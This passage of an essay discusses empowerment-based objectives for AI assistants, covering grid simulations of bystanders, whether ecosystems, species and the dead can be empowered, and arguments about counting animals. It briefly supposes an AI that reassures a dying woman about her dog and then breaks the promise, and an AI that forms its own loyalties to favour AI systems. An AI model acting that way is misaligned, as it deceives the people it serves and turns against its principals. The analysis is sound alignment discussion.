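Some made-up numbers show how such a loss can arise. Suppose the user has 1 bit and the bystander has 3. Stepping aside would raise the user to 3 bits and leave the bystander at 3, while pushing the box would raise the user to 3 but cut the bystander to 1. An assistant that counts only the user is indifferent between the two. One that adds up both people's bits steps aside, and neither person loses anything. Now suppose the only way to free the user takes 2.5 bits from the bystander. The sum would fall from 4 to 3.5, so the assistant that counts both leaves the user stuck. If freeing the user takes only 1 bit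 from the bystander, the sum rises to 5, so the assistant goes ahead and the bystander loses out despite being counted.

As with the hens, anyone on the list can still lose empowerment under a plain sum of empowerment. A natural next step would be to test a minimum level of empowerment for each person in the same grids.

Limiting what the assistant could do worked less well. The assistant that could only push boxes had fewer ways to cause harm, but the restriction mainly made it less helpful to the user. Yang and colleagues also suggest that future work combine empowerment with social norms or with rough guesses about what people in general want. They doubt that joint empowerment would scale to many bystanders, because the assistant would need to know what each of them can do. That would be even harder to know for hens or hedgehogs.

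### A robot, a key and a locked door

Heitzig and Potham ran a smaller simulation in 2025 to test their goal-based measure of human power. A robot and one human share a grid, and a locked door stands between the human and a green square. The human wants to reach the square, but the robot has no information about this goal and treats every open square as a possible one.

The robot first learns how the human would behave for each possible goal, and then learns which of its own actions increase the human's power. Heitzig and Potham trained it five times from different random starting points. In all five runs the robot picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way so the human could get through. The last step is the most informative, because unlocking the door would not have helped the human if the robot had stayed in the doorway.

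This proof of concept uses a single tiny grid with only one human in it, so it can't show what happens to anyone else.

Heitzig and Potham do consider two humans, but in a calculation rather than a simulation. A robot dividing a fixed amount of some resource will usually split it equally, unless power grows much faster than the resource does. Suppose a person's power in bits is the square of their share. An equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit, while giving everything to one person leaves them with 1 bit and the other with none. Their formula ranks the second outcome higher, even though it is designed to penalize inequality, because the two people's disempowerment adds up to 1.5, compared with about 1.68 for the equal split. So someone can be in the beneficiary set, with the same standing as everyone else, and still end up with nothing.

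In August 2026 Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper that would estimate their measures at larger scale and test the approach empirically. It doesn't seem to have appeared yet. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) is the nearest thing, a theoretical paper with some simulations. It compares the original bit-counting measure of empowerment with the one based on goals, again for a single human, and proves that the two can differ greatly. An assistant that maximises the original measure may give someone a panel with a thousand lighting settings they don't care about rather than four buttons that open the four rooms they might want to enter. In randomly generated one-step environments, the two scores correlated but ranked the same situation highest only about half the time.

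This matters for interpreting the Disempower-Grid results because a bystander could in principle lose bits of empowerment without losing anything they might want. In the hallway grid, however, the bystander's reward fell along with their empowerment, so they were worse off.

### From bystanders to animals

The bystanders in these simulations all stand for humans. Yang and colleagues show that bystanders left out of an assistant's objective can lose power even when nobody intends it and nobody's goals conflict. This counts against assistants that serve only their user, but not against a humans-only target, which would include the neighbour as well as Marta.

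The result partly carries over to animals, because nothing in the grids depends on the bystander's species. The bystander is a marker that follows a path-planning program, and it could equally represent a hedgehog. An AI that counted only humans would have no reason of its own to leave a gap in a fence for the hedgehog, even if the gap did people no harm. But the simulated user can't object, whereas Marta could tell the robot to move the boxes away from her neighbour's door or to leave the gap. The grids therefore leave out indirect inclusion, which is the main protection that a humans-only target offers to everyone else.

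These simulations don't show whether counting animals is safe for humans. The closest evidence is the joint-empowerment result, which is mildly discouraging because adding a second beneficiary made the first worse off. But that simulation added only one beneficiary, with the same abilities as the user, while the dilution worry is about large numbers of much weaker beings.

A direct test would put several simulated humans in a grid with a varying number of animal-like agents, say one, ten and a hundred, that have fewer moves and make more mistakes. It would train three assistants on the same grids: one that counts only the humans, one that counts everyone, and one that counts everyone but sets a floor under each human's power. It would compare how the worst-off human fares under each, in both empowerment and goals reached. If dilution is a real danger, that human should do worse under the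 second assistant as the number of animals grows. If the floor works, the third assistant should keep that human as safe as the first does. The experimenter should then repeat the test with errors in the assistant's estimate of human power, because the floor relies on that estimate. Many of the grids should start with nobody trapped.

None of the simulations described here did this, though another group may have tried something similar. A first attempt would take few resources. Disempower-Grid is open source, and Yang and colleagues report that training one assistant in one grid takes about three minutes on a single graphics card, although a hundred extra agents would slow that down.

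## Whether ecosystems, species and the dead can be empowered

It makes sense to ask how an AI could increase the power of hens or simulated bystanders, because they can act: hens peck levers and the bystanders walk down hallways. It is less clear that the question makes sense for a river, a species or someone who has died. If it doesn't, an AI can't empower them, however much humans give up, and anyone who wants the AI to take account of them has to ask for something other than empowerment.

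### Three conditions

The formulas for empowerment imply a test for who can have it. An AI can empower a being only if:

1. the being has actions of its own, meaning that in some situation it could do at least two things with different results;
2. there are goals those actions could serve, so that it would act differently if it had a different goal;
3. it still exists to act, now or later.

The condition about actions comes from channel capacity. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions that all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. If just one action had a different effect, its empowerment would be 1 bit.

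A being that has no power now can still be empowered. Someone tied to a chair has close to zero bits of empowerment, and an AI can raise that by untying them. A stone also has zero bits, but no change to its surroundings would let it act.

The condition about goals comes from Heitzig and Potham's measure. Formally, a goal is just a set of states of the world, so anyone could write a list of goals for a stone, but the list means nothing unless the goals would affect what the stone does. To measure this effect, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as the number of bits an observer would learn about a being's goal by watching what happens. It is zero for anything that would behave the same way under every goal. Someone who prefers the original measure, channel capacity, could drop the condition because that measure doesn't mention goals. But then a machine that jerks its arm about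 at random could score well, and it's hard to say whom any extra power would serve.

The last condition excludes the dead, but a being can pause and still meet it. Steven Luper's *Death* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002, last revised July 2026) describes water bears, tiny animals whose vital activities stop when they dry out and start again when they get wet. Over a long enough horizon, a dried-out water bear has some power, and so does a person under anaesthetic. Philosophers disagree about whether a dead person goes on existing as a corpse, but that doesn't matter here because a corpse can't act.

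The conditions determine only whether the concept of power applies to something. A thermostat arguably meets them, because it can turn the heating on or off and its setting affects when it does so, but few people would add it to a beneficiary set. A being that fails the conditions may still need protection.

| Case | Has actions of its own | Goals affect what it does | Still exists to act | Apt notion |
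|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Empowerment, along with protection |
| A river | No | No | Exists, but can't act | Protection |
| A species | Only its members do | Only its members' goals do | Exists, but only its members act | Protection |
| A person who has died | No longer | No longer | No | Respect for past wishes |

The hen is the easy case. She can walk to the feeder when she is hungry or to the nest box when she is about to lay, so she has some power, though it is hard to measure how much.

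### Counting a river's states as its options

One could reply that a river can be in many different states, and that an AI could count these as the river's options. A river that can stand at eight different levels would then have log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of empowerment.

One problem is that many things would then count as powerful. A lottery machine that draws six balls from 49 can produce nearly 14 million combinations, or about 24 bits, while the free humans in the earlier calculation had 10 bits. But empowerment is supposed to measure control, and the machine has no control over which combination it draws.

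Heitzig and Potham's formula is of limited help here because it counts goals that come about whether or not the being's pursuit of them made any difference. Suppose a river passes through eight levels over a season, one per step and always in the same order. With a discount of 0.99 per step and an exponent of 2, the formula gives the river about 2.9 bits, nearly as much as a person who can choose freely among eight outcomes. Heitzig and Potham apply the measure only to humans, who do have actions, so they didn't need to rule out cases like the river. But the measure seems flawed for humans too, because a prisoner whom guards march through eight rooms on a fixed schedule would get the same 2.9 bits.

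A rule that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use in their proofs could repair the formula. They count a goal as reached only if it is the first of the possible goals to come about. The river always reaches the same level first, so it scores log₂ 1, which is zero. The prisoner also scores zero. They introduced the rule to make the mathematics work and don't claim that people care about the order of outcomes, but it suggests that a designer could build the condition about actions into the formula.

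An AI that ignored the condition would have reasons to change rivers in ways that people who want them counted presumably don't want. Sluices and pumps can take a river to levels it would never reach on its own, so an AI that counted the levels a river could reach would do well by turning it into a canal. The goal-based formula also gives higher scores to rivers with predictable courses. A river that ends up in one of four channels at random scores minus 2 bits, if those channels are the only goals on its list, while a river with one fixed course scores zero. The AI would therefore have a reason to line the banks with concrete.

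A more careful defender could say that a river does act, since it cuts into its banks, drops silt and floods fields. If we treat its rate of flow as the action and the shape of its banks as the result, the channel between them has some capacity. The mathematics allows this, and Salge and colleagues call the measure universal because it applies to any system that can be described with probabilities. But the channel's capacity describes what would happen if something chose the rate of flow, and in a wild river rain and gravity determine it. If engineers upstream choose the rate, the capacity measures their empowerment rather than the river's.

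### Whether an ecosystem has a good of its own

A river may have no power and still have interests that an AI should respect. Holmes Rolston, an American environmental philosopher, made the best-known case for taking species and ecosystems seriously in *Environmental Ethics* (1988). He starts with single organisms. A tree feels nothing, but it heals its wounds and grows towards the light, so some things are good for it and others bad. He argues that a species keeps a form of life going for much longer than any organism, so extinction destroys more than the organisms that die. He concedes that an ecosystem has no genome or brain and doesn't defend itself, but he values it for producing and sustaining living things that do.

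Others go further and say that ecosystems have goals. A forest grows back after a fire and a polluted lake slowly clears, which looks like a return to health.

Harley Cahen argued in *Against the Moral Considerability of Ecosystems* (1988) that a system can have interests only if it really is directed at a goal. *Consider the Xenobot*, a conference paper on living machines, lists this criterion among several rivals, including being alive and merely existing. Cahen separates goals from by-products. Lynx eat hares because they are hungry, and hares breed when there is food. The two populations may settle into a rough balance, but nothing aims at that balance. He allows one exception. A community's stability could be a real goal if natural selection worked on whole communities, so that some survived because of how they functioned as communities. Mainstream biology gave him little reason to think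 that selection often works this way.

Elliott Sober raised a related worry in *Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism* (1986), that needs are too easy to ascribe. If an ecosystem needs whatever keeps it going, then a car needs oil in the same sense. John Basl extends this argument in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019). On the account he uses, an outcome is a goal if it was selected for, which excludes ecosystems. But design can also give things goals, so machines have them too, and he concludes that having goals of this kind isn't enough to make anything matter morally.

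McShane (2014), in *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited*, contends that the arguments that organisms have a good of their own but ecosystems don't are fatally flawed. *How Ecological Collectives Are Morally Considerable* points out that a human body is itself an ecological collective, because of the microbes living in it. If so, being made of many organisms can't disqualify something from having a good of its own.

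That last point is right and consistent with the three conditions. When a honeybee swarm needs a home, scouts inspect holes in trees and recruit one another by dancing, and the swarm flies to the site that has gathered enough scouts. The swarm has options, and its behaviour depends on what it is looking for. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could define a group's power through goals that its members pursue together, and a swarm would fit that definition well. A forest wouldn't, because no tree or deer adjusts its behaviour to what would be good for the forest.

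Even if McShane is right that a forest has a good of its own, it doesn't follow that the forest has power, since drought can be bad for a forest that has no choices to lose. So the unresolved argument over interests bears on whether an AI should protect ecosystems, not on whether it can empower them. In a preprint on a declaration that ecosystems have intrinsic value, J. A. Newman argues that only a strong, objective kind of value could create duties that bind people whatever their attitudes, and doubts that ecosystems have it. *How Ecological Collectives Are Morally Considerable* doesn't need that kind of value, because it bases concern for ecosystems on human moral feelings, in a tradition from David Hume through Darwin to the conservationist Aldo Leopold. An AI could protect a river on that basis without ascribing any goals to it.

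A target that counted animals would protect much of the river. Removing a weir, for example, lets salmon swim further upstream. But rabbits on an island may have plenty of options while they eat its last rare plants, and an AI that counted only the power of animals would have little reason to stop them. Protecting the plants would require a separate rule.

### Species as individuals

The biologist Michael Ghiselin, in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), and the philosopher David Hull, in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), argued that a species is a particular thing that begins at some time and place, changes, and ends. Organisms are its parts, much as cells are parts of an organism. This differs from the common view of a species as a kind, like gold, that any number of things can belong to. If Ghiselin and Hull are right, animals exactly like tigers that evolved on another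 planet wouldn't be tigers, because they wouldn't belong to the tiger lineage.

This view helps Rolston, because it answers the objection that a species is an abstraction and so can't be lost or damaged as a particular thing can. But it doesn't show that a species can act, since mountains and storms, which don't act, are also particular things with a beginning and an end.

Evolving is the best candidate for something that a species does and its members don't. Luper notes that collections of organisms can evolve by natural selection while a single dog can't. But when a species grows thicker fur as the climate cools, it does so because animals with thin fur leave fewer young, which would happen whether or not it was good for the species. The change therefore doesn't show that the species is acting to save itself. A species can even evolve in a way that threatens its survival, which a being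 guided by the goal of surviving wouldn't do. For example, a gene on the Y chromosome that makes its carriers father only sons can spread quickly, because each carrier passes it to all his offspring, until too few females are left.

An AI can protect a species but can't empower it, and protecting it may mean taking power from its members. In 1987 biologists caught the last wild California condor, which left all 27 surviving birds in captivity. Each captured bird lost most of what it could do. The breeding programme saved the species and began returning condors to the wild in 1992. An AI that aimed only to empower the living birds would have opposed the capture, unless it expected enough of them to be released. To approve of the capture for the sake of later condors, the AI would have to count birds that hadn't hatched, which brings back the problems of population ethics.

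### Whether anything can harm the dead

A person who has died met all three conditions while alive. Philosophers in this debate don't claim that the dead still act, but they disagree about whether anything that happens now can be good or bad for the dead. If it can, an AI might owe the dead something other than power.

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) thought that even death doesn't harm the person who dies. In Luper's reconstruction, he starts from the view that only pleasant experiences are good for us in themselves and only painful ones are bad. Being dead isn't an experience, and it doesn't cause painful ones, so it isn't bad for us. The same reasoning applies to slandering dead people or breaking promises made to them.

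Thomas Nagel objected that something can be bad for us by preventing good experiences, as when a sedated person sleeps through a party they would have loved. This explains how death can be bad for us, but not how later events can be, because slander can't reduce the pleasure in a life that is over. Most philosophers who defend posthumous harm reject the idea that only experiences count, and hold that it is bad for us when our desires are not satisfied, whether or not we notice. In Luper's example, a parent wants their daughter, who has moved out of reach for good, to be happy. If she is, the desire is satisfied, although the parent will never know.

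Joel Feinberg defined harm as the invasion of an interest, and he thought some interests outlive their owner, much as an estate's debts and claims do. Ernest Partridge objected that an interest has to belong to somebody. *The interests of the dead* quotes him on what duties to the dead would imply: "We owe X to P, and there is no P". Feinberg first suggested that the interest itself was harmed, which few found satisfying, and later adopted an answer from George Pitcher.

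In *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), Pitcher says that the victim of a harm done after death is the person as they were when alive. If someone ruins my name after I die, they make it true that my wish to be remembered well was always going to fail. I was worse off for that while I was alive, though I couldn't have known. Pitcher says the slander doesn't change the past, because later events often make things true of earlier times without causing anything then. For example, if the world were to end during the next presidency, the current president would already be the second-to-last.

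David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019) is the most thorough recent defence of the view that events after a person's death can harm them. Timmerman (2022) summarises the argument in *David Boonin*, a review of the book. Carol secretly cheats on Bob, who never finds out and never feels any different. Most readers agree that she harms him, and Boonin argues that the best explanation is that she frustrates his desires. People also have desires about what happens after they die, so others can harm them by frustrating those desires too. Boonin's main case is the painter Clyfford Still, who wanted his work kept together in a single museum or else locked away from the public. About thirty years after his death, a museum took roughly 2,400 pieces. Boonin thinks this was good for Still, and that splitting up the collection would have harmed him.

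Boonin rejects the details of Feinberg's and Pitcher's account but also places the harm in the person's lifetime. Some object that causes can't work backwards. He replies that they can't work instantly over long distances either, yet Carol harms Bob the moment she cheats, wherever he is. Timmerman accepts the parallel but suspects that it counts against desire-based views in general. He also thinks the book will mainly persuade readers who already share its starting intuitions. That seems fair, since someone who feels that Bob isn't harmed has no reason to take the second step.

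Luper, who has defended a desire-based view, firmly holds that the dead have no level of welfare now. He thinks asking how well off a corpse is makes no more sense than asking how well off a block of concrete is. He also reports the objection that nobody has reason to care about a desire they no longer have. Derek Parfit answered that only some desires are conditional on our continuing to have them. A child may want a toy only for as long as the wish lasts, but a parent's wish for a child's happiness isn't conditional in this way.

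So the people who argue hardest for posthumous harm say that it belongs to a life that has ended. If they are right, an AI has a reason to respect what Still wanted, but their view gives the AI no way to make him more powerful.

### Honouring a wish and giving power

Respecting the wishes of the dead affects power, but only the power of people who are still alive. Suppose Marta, from the flat with the blocked hallway, expects to die in five years and wants her dog to live with a neighbour afterwards. This goal can count in the formula for goal-attainment capability even though she will be dead when it comes about. With a discount of 0.99 per year, her capability for this goal is about 0.95 if executors always follow wills, and about 0.48 if they follow only half of them. Marta therefore has more power today if she can rely on people, or on her robot, to keep their word after she dies.

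She gets no such credit under the original measure, which counts only effects that the agent will later sense. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which relates empowerment to energy use, applies the same restriction unless it states otherwise. On this point the goal-based measure seems closer to what people mean by power, because someone who can't leave a will that others will follow lacks an ability that most adults have.

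If a designer leaves Marta on the list after she dies, the goal-based formula still produces a score for her, but the score is useless. The formula covers every goal she might have had, including the dog going to the neighbour and the dog going to a shelter. Either outcome meets one of those goals and fails the other, so her score is the same. This didn't matter while she was alive, because she could steer towards the outcome she preferred. Now the AI has to know what she wanted, and an empowerment target is designed to work without that knowledge. To have the AI honour her wishes, a designer would have to add a small, separate rule based on preferences.

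A humans-only target that leaves out the dead gives some support to such a rule, because the living gain from it. Coherent extrapolated volition, which consults only living people, would also support it if those people would want wills honoured. But once Marta is dead, breaking the promise takes no power from her, and if nobody else finds out, it takes none from the living either. An AI that only looks ahead might therefore reassure her and then do something else with the dog. A partial answer is that the AI could bind itself to the promise, which would then still hold after her death. Heitzig and Potham show, in a simplified model, that their robot would tend to bind itself to future behaviour where it can, because people plan better when they know what it will do.

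The same reasoning limits how far an AI should honour the wishes of the dead. A will that forbids building on a field forever gives the owner a little more power while they live, but takes options from everyone who comes later. An AI that counts the living would honour the wish about the dog and, at some point, stop honouring the one about the field. If Boonin is right, the dead owner would have a claim of their own, which the AI would have to weigh in that decision.

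### Power held by a proxy

An AI could give more power to a proxy for a river or a dead person, such as a legal guardian, an executor or an AI re-creation of the person who died. This empowers the proxy, who is usually a living human. Whether it also empowers the river or the dead person depends on whether their behaviour steers what the proxy does.

A hen lives in a barn with four doors that she can't open. Her keeper watches where she waits and opens that door. This gives her 2 bits of empowerment, because if she had waited somewhere else, a different door would have opened. If the keeper opened the doors on a timetable instead, the hen would still be looked after and might spend just as long outside. But she would get no empowerment from the doors, because where she waited would no longer affect which one opened.

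A proxy can also preserve power for someone who will need it later. If Marta is unconscious for a month, a guardian who pays her rent protects the choices she will have when she wakes up. If she will never wake up, her case is closer to that of the dead, and the guardian can only go by what she used to want.

A river's guardian, unlike the attentive keeper, has to supply the goal. The guardian measures oxygen and water levels and acts on the readings, so the river's condition affects what the guardian does. But the oxygen reading doesn't depend on anything the river wants, whereas the hen would have waited at another door if she had wanted something else. Given the same readings, one guardian might try to bring back salmon and another might flood the valley to make a lake for birds, so the power to choose between those futures belongs to the guardian.

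An executor's case is different because Marta did steer the outcome while she was alive, by signing her will. An executor who has to follow the will closely carries out her choice, while one with wide discretion can replace it. An AI that tried to empower the dead by giving executors more options would therefore weaken the only influence the dead ever had over what came after them. Giving a river's guardian more power can also leave the river less protected, since a guardian who can license a dam is more dangerous to it than one who can't. Such proxies need enough power to stop others from doing harm, and firm limits on what they may do themselves.

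If a designer adds a river to the beneficiary set and uses its guardian's power as the river's score, the guardian counts twice. Suppose one person with 10 bits of power is guardian to 100 rivers. Under Heitzig and Potham's way of adding up power, an extra bit for that person would be worth 101 times as much as an extra bit for a neighbour who also has 10. People would have a reason to collect guardianships, and the neighbour would lose protection without any river gaining power.

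## The argument from human distinctiveness

An AI could give a hen more power, because she has goals of her own and acts to achieve them. According to the objection from human distinctiveness, it shouldn't aim to, because power over one's future is worth promoting only in humans. Some people who hold this view say that only humans have a certain capacity, such as reason, moral agency or the ability to keep setting oneself new goals. Others say that being human is enough, whatever a particular human can do.

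To justify a humans-only target, the argument has to show that a hen's power should count for nothing. Showing that humans matter more isn't enough, because an AI can give some weight to a hen's power and still help humans far more.

### Reason, responsibility and chosen goals

Written out, the argument from capacity goes like this:

1. An AI should promote a being's power only if that being can weigh reasons, answer for what it does and choose its own goals.
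2. Every human can do these things.
3. Nothing else can.
4. So an AI should promote the power of every human and of nothing else.

The opening premise has some appeal, but it treats one reason for valuing power, that it lets us govern our own lives, as the only reason. Someone who gets the chance to leave her village can ask whether she ought to go, and may wonder for decades whether she chose well. A hen given a second door just uses it or doesn't, so the door adds little if power matters only for that reason. But power may matter for simpler reasons too. A second door lets a hen get away from a bird that pecks her, which is good for her even though she has no view about how her life should go.

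The premise that every human has the capacity is false. Newborn babies don't have it, and neither do people with the most profound cognitive disabilities or in the last stages of dementia. Suppose Marta, the woman with the blocked hallway, develops dementia. She no longer makes plans or weighs reasons, but she still likes to go out and sit in the garden. The argument from capacity implies that clearing the hallway for her is no longer part of the robot's aim. Nearly everyone would say that the robot should still clear it. But whatever reason there now is to help Marta reach the garden seems to be a reason to help her dog reach it too.

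A defender can weaken the requirement until Marta meets it, for example by requiring only that a being has preferences and acts on them, but then the dog meets it too. Marta's past plans are a reason to include her, but that reason doesn't cover a human who never made any. Peter Singer would give up the claim that all human lives have equal value. In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), he proposes a graduated view that applies to animals as well as humans. His view is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a humans-only target, since much of that target's appeal is that it protects every human.

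The premise that only humans have the capacity may not stay true. *Slandering Speciesism* observes that people have always imagined non-humans they would recognise as moral equals, like the crowd in the *Star Wars* cantina. An alien that could argue and keep its word would qualify. So would an AI system that could really weigh reasons and choose its goals, even if it felt nothing, and it would do so ahead of a newborn baby. People dispute whether any present system does this or only produces text that reads as though it did. But engineers are trying to build the capacity, so a designer who wants to exclude AI systems from the beneficiary set permanently shouldn't rely on it.

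### What someone could have been

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan has an original answer to the problem of humans who lack the capacity. By a person he means someone who is self-conscious and at least minimally rational. A modal person, in his terms, isn't a person and can't become one, but could have been one. An example is someone who suffered severe brain damage soon after birth. His tentative argument runs roughly as follows:

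1. Persons have a higher moral status than other beings, so their interests count for more.
2. A being that could have been a person also has a higher status than it would otherwise have.
3. Almost every human who isn't a person and can't become one could have been one, and no animal could.
4. So almost all of these humans have a higher status than an animal with similar mental abilities.

Kagan suggests an analogy with regret. How much it makes sense to regret missing out on something good may depend on how close one came to getting it. In *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, DeGrazia (2016) replies with an example from American football. Fans feel worse about a field goal attempt that bounces off the upright than about one that goes far wide, but the team gets no points for either.

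DeGrazia also describes two infants who lack the upper part of the brain and will never be conscious. One had a developmental accident in the womb. The other has a genetic condition, and we are to assume that this infant couldn't have existed with different genes. On Kagan's view, only the infant who had the accident could have been a person, so that infant has the higher status. An AI that followed this rule in a care home would have to look up the cause of each resident's disability before deciding how much their power counted. Kagan doubts that a small genetic change would have produced a different individual, but he accepts the result for any case where it would. This is more damaging than the football example, because it gives different status to people whom the argument is supposed to treat alike.

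In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan argues that the rule covers fewer people than Kagan thinks. He believes that each of us is essentially a mind, so something that never had the capacity for consciousness could not have been one of us. In most people with severe cognitive impairments, he says, the damage occurred before consciousness began. If so, they could never have been persons, and Kagan's argument doesn't apply to them. McMahan admits that this view of identity is controversial.

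He also objects, independently of this, that if what a being could have been matters, what it could still become should matter at least as much. But then a late foetus might count for more than an adult with a severe disability, which few people would accept. The same reasoning might raise the status of dogs. McMahan and DeGrazia both imagine a genetic treatment that increases a dog's mental abilities until it is a person. DeGrazia argues that once the treatment existed, any normal dog would be a modal person and would outrank a human whose genes had ruled out personhood from the start.

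Even if Kagan could answer all of this, he would have shown only that humans count for more. DeGrazia notes that animals may still count a lot on Kagan's view, and that Kagan thinks most of the harm people do to them is unjustified. *Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities* (2021) also questions the ranking. It argues that our intuitions give less support than one might expect to the claim that a harm to a human is worse than an equally severe harm to a dog.

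### Being human as a reason

The argument from membership asks nothing of the individual. Carl Cohen, an American philosopher who defended medical experiments on animals in 1986, based his version on kinds:

1. A being's moral standing depends on what kind of being it is, and not on a test of its own abilities.
2. Humans are the kind of being that makes moral judgements.
3. No animal is of such a kind.
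4. So every human has the standing that goes with moral judgement, and no animal does.

This covers newborn babies and Marta with dementia. But it's hard to see why someone's standing should depend on what others of their kind can do. The philosopher James Rachels imagined a chimpanzee who learns to read, discusses science and asks to attend university. It would be odd to turn him away because normal chimpanzees can't read.

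Every individual also belongs to many kinds. A hen is a bird, but she is also a conscious animal, and some conscious animals, humans, make moral judgements. Nathan Nobis raised this objection to Cohen's argument in 2004. If some members' ability to make moral judgements gives moral standing to every member of their kind, Cohen needs a reason why the relevant kind is the species. AI systems make the problem harder, because the relevant kind could be computer programs, most of which can't reason, or one particular model and its copies.

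Cohen still traces human standing back to an ability. Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, thinks that no ability could do that job, and that humans don't need one to. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. There is no point of view above all creatures from which some of them matter more than others.
2. So things matter only from some creature's point of view, and human ethics starts from the human one.
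3. People already treat "she's a human being" as a reason to help, without basing it on anything further.
4. Loyalty to one's species is an intelligible ethical reason, much like loyalty to a people or a culture.
5. So humans may give other humans special consideration because they are human.

Williams says that when we hear there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking anything more about them. Someone who replaced "human" with "self-aware" or "rational" would have to check each case, and would still have to explain why those properties matter. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters for the same reason, since we value that too.

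Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, still argues that ignoring interests merely because they aren't human is in important respects like racism and sexism. Williams distinguishes them because racists, when they had to justify themselves, falsely claimed that their victims were less intelligent or less moral, while people who say "they're human" don't rely on any such claim. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could treat race as a basic reason in the same way. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, not how they have to work. Grau's reading seems right, but if a racist could reason in the same form, the form can't be what makes the reasoning acceptable.

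*Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* also defends the claim that one can favour one's own species without prejudice, but by a different route from Kagan's. An unprejudiced view can still be wrong, though, and favouring humans is not the same as empowering only humans. *Slandering Speciesism* notes that people have thought being human is sufficient for our moral status, but nobody has thought it necessary. Excluding all other beings would require it to be necessary, which Williams doesn't claim. He treats sympathy for animals as part of a humane outlook and grants that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies.

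### Aliens who mean well

Williams tests species loyalty with a story about aliens who come to Earth. They are reasonable and very kind, and have been much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that they must run these societies themselves, because too much self-assertion by a species leads to instability. So they plan to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and of some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, and that the appeal makes sense because people already rely on it.

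He then imagines a harder case, in which the aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. He argues that people who reject species loyalty might have to agree, since by their own standards any reluctance could be just another self-serving prejudice. The only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

Singer answered in 2009 that people ask this question in wars and other conflicts between groups, instead of asking what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find it necessary to remove humanity. But if that were the only way to avoid much greater misery and injustice, he would side with what was right and not with his species. Grau reports that Savulescu, by contrast, treats self-interest as a source of reasons separate from morality, so humans could have good reason to save themselves even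 if morality favoured the aliens.

The milder version of the story is more useful for an empowerment target. The resisters can object to alien managers without appealing to species loyalty. They can say that humans would lose much of their control over their own future, and that this is bad for any being with a future to control. The aliens could accept that reason, since it applies to them too. Williams warns that principles humans share with aliens might not protect human peculiarities, and he may be right if the principles concern only suffering or stability. A shared principle about power would protect those peculiarities better, especially if it included a human floor.

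Loyalty to humanity is also a weak reason for anyone who isn't human. If humans may favour humans because they are human, aliens may favour aliens, and an AI that formed its own loyalties could favour AI systems. A designer can try to avoid this by building an AI that promotes human power without needing a reason, as a tool would. But if the AI becomes able to question its aims, an argument based on membership in humanity gives it no reason to keep promoting human power. It might find a reason in an argument about why power matters to any being that has it.

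Loyalty also has limits. Most people accept that loyalty to family allows parents to spend more on their own children than on other people's, but it doesn't allow them to walk past a stranger's drowning child. If loyalty to a species works similarly, an AI acting for humans could put them first, but it should still free a trapped hedgehog when nobody loses anything by it.

### Dignity and rank

Human dignity is a central idea in human rights, and some of its defenders tie it to the claim that humans rank above other animals. George Kateb, an American political theorist, gave a secular defence of human dignity in *Human Dignity* (2011). He distinguishes the dignity of individuals, who are all equal in status, from the dignity of the human species, which rests on its difference from every other species. In his view, humans are the only species that is partly not natural, because language and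 free action let them become things that nature didn't determine.

Williams would ask why being unlike other species makes humans better than them. He points out that the spread and variety of insects is as spectacular as anything evolution has produced. A religious believer can answer that God made human beings in his image. Catholic teaching adds that no illness or disability takes away the dignity this gives them, so humans who can't reason don't pose a problem for this view. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter of papal teaching, applies the Church's teaching on the human person to AI. Its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence".

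People outside the faith have no reason to accept its account of dignity. That account is also inconsistent with Williams's argument, which starts by denying that humans have any special importance in the scheme of things.

Humans can have a special status without being the only beings that count. Kateb thinks humanity's fitting task is to act as steward of nature. Pope Francis wrote in *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, that other creatures don't exist ultimately for our sake. The idea of dignity does support a limit on how anyone may treat a human being. Nobody may enslave or torture a person, however much others would gain. The natural counterpart in an AI's objective is a human floor that applies to each person separately, which leaves open who else counts.

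Kymlicka (2017), in *Human rights without human supremacism*, argues that defending human rights doesn't require ranking humans above animals. Early defenders of the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights appealed to human superiority over animals. Later defenders appealed instead to things that humans share with animals, such as having a vulnerable body and experiencing the world from inside it. In the past decade or so, writers whom Kymlicka calls the new dignitarians have brought the ranking back. He considers this philosophically suspect and politically self-defeating. The second charge depends partly on psychological evidence.

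The right not to be tortured shows why the philosophical point is plausible. A prisoner has this right because torture would cause him agony and break his will. Torturing him would be just as wrong if biologists discovered that dolphins were as intelligent as he is, so being more intelligent than dolphins can't be what gives him the right.

Free speech and the vote are harder cases because they depend on abilities that animals lack, and a follower of Kateb could say that only human dignity explains them. But an ability can explain why someone needs a particular right without making that person superior. People who form political opinions need a vote, just as people who use wheelchairs need ramps, but neither need shows that the interests of others don't count.

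### More goals, so more to empower

There is also a version of the argument that applies only to empowerment:

1. An empowerment target values the range of goals that a being can reach.
2. Humans have far more possible goals than any animal.
3. So an AI with such a target should empower humans and leave animals out.

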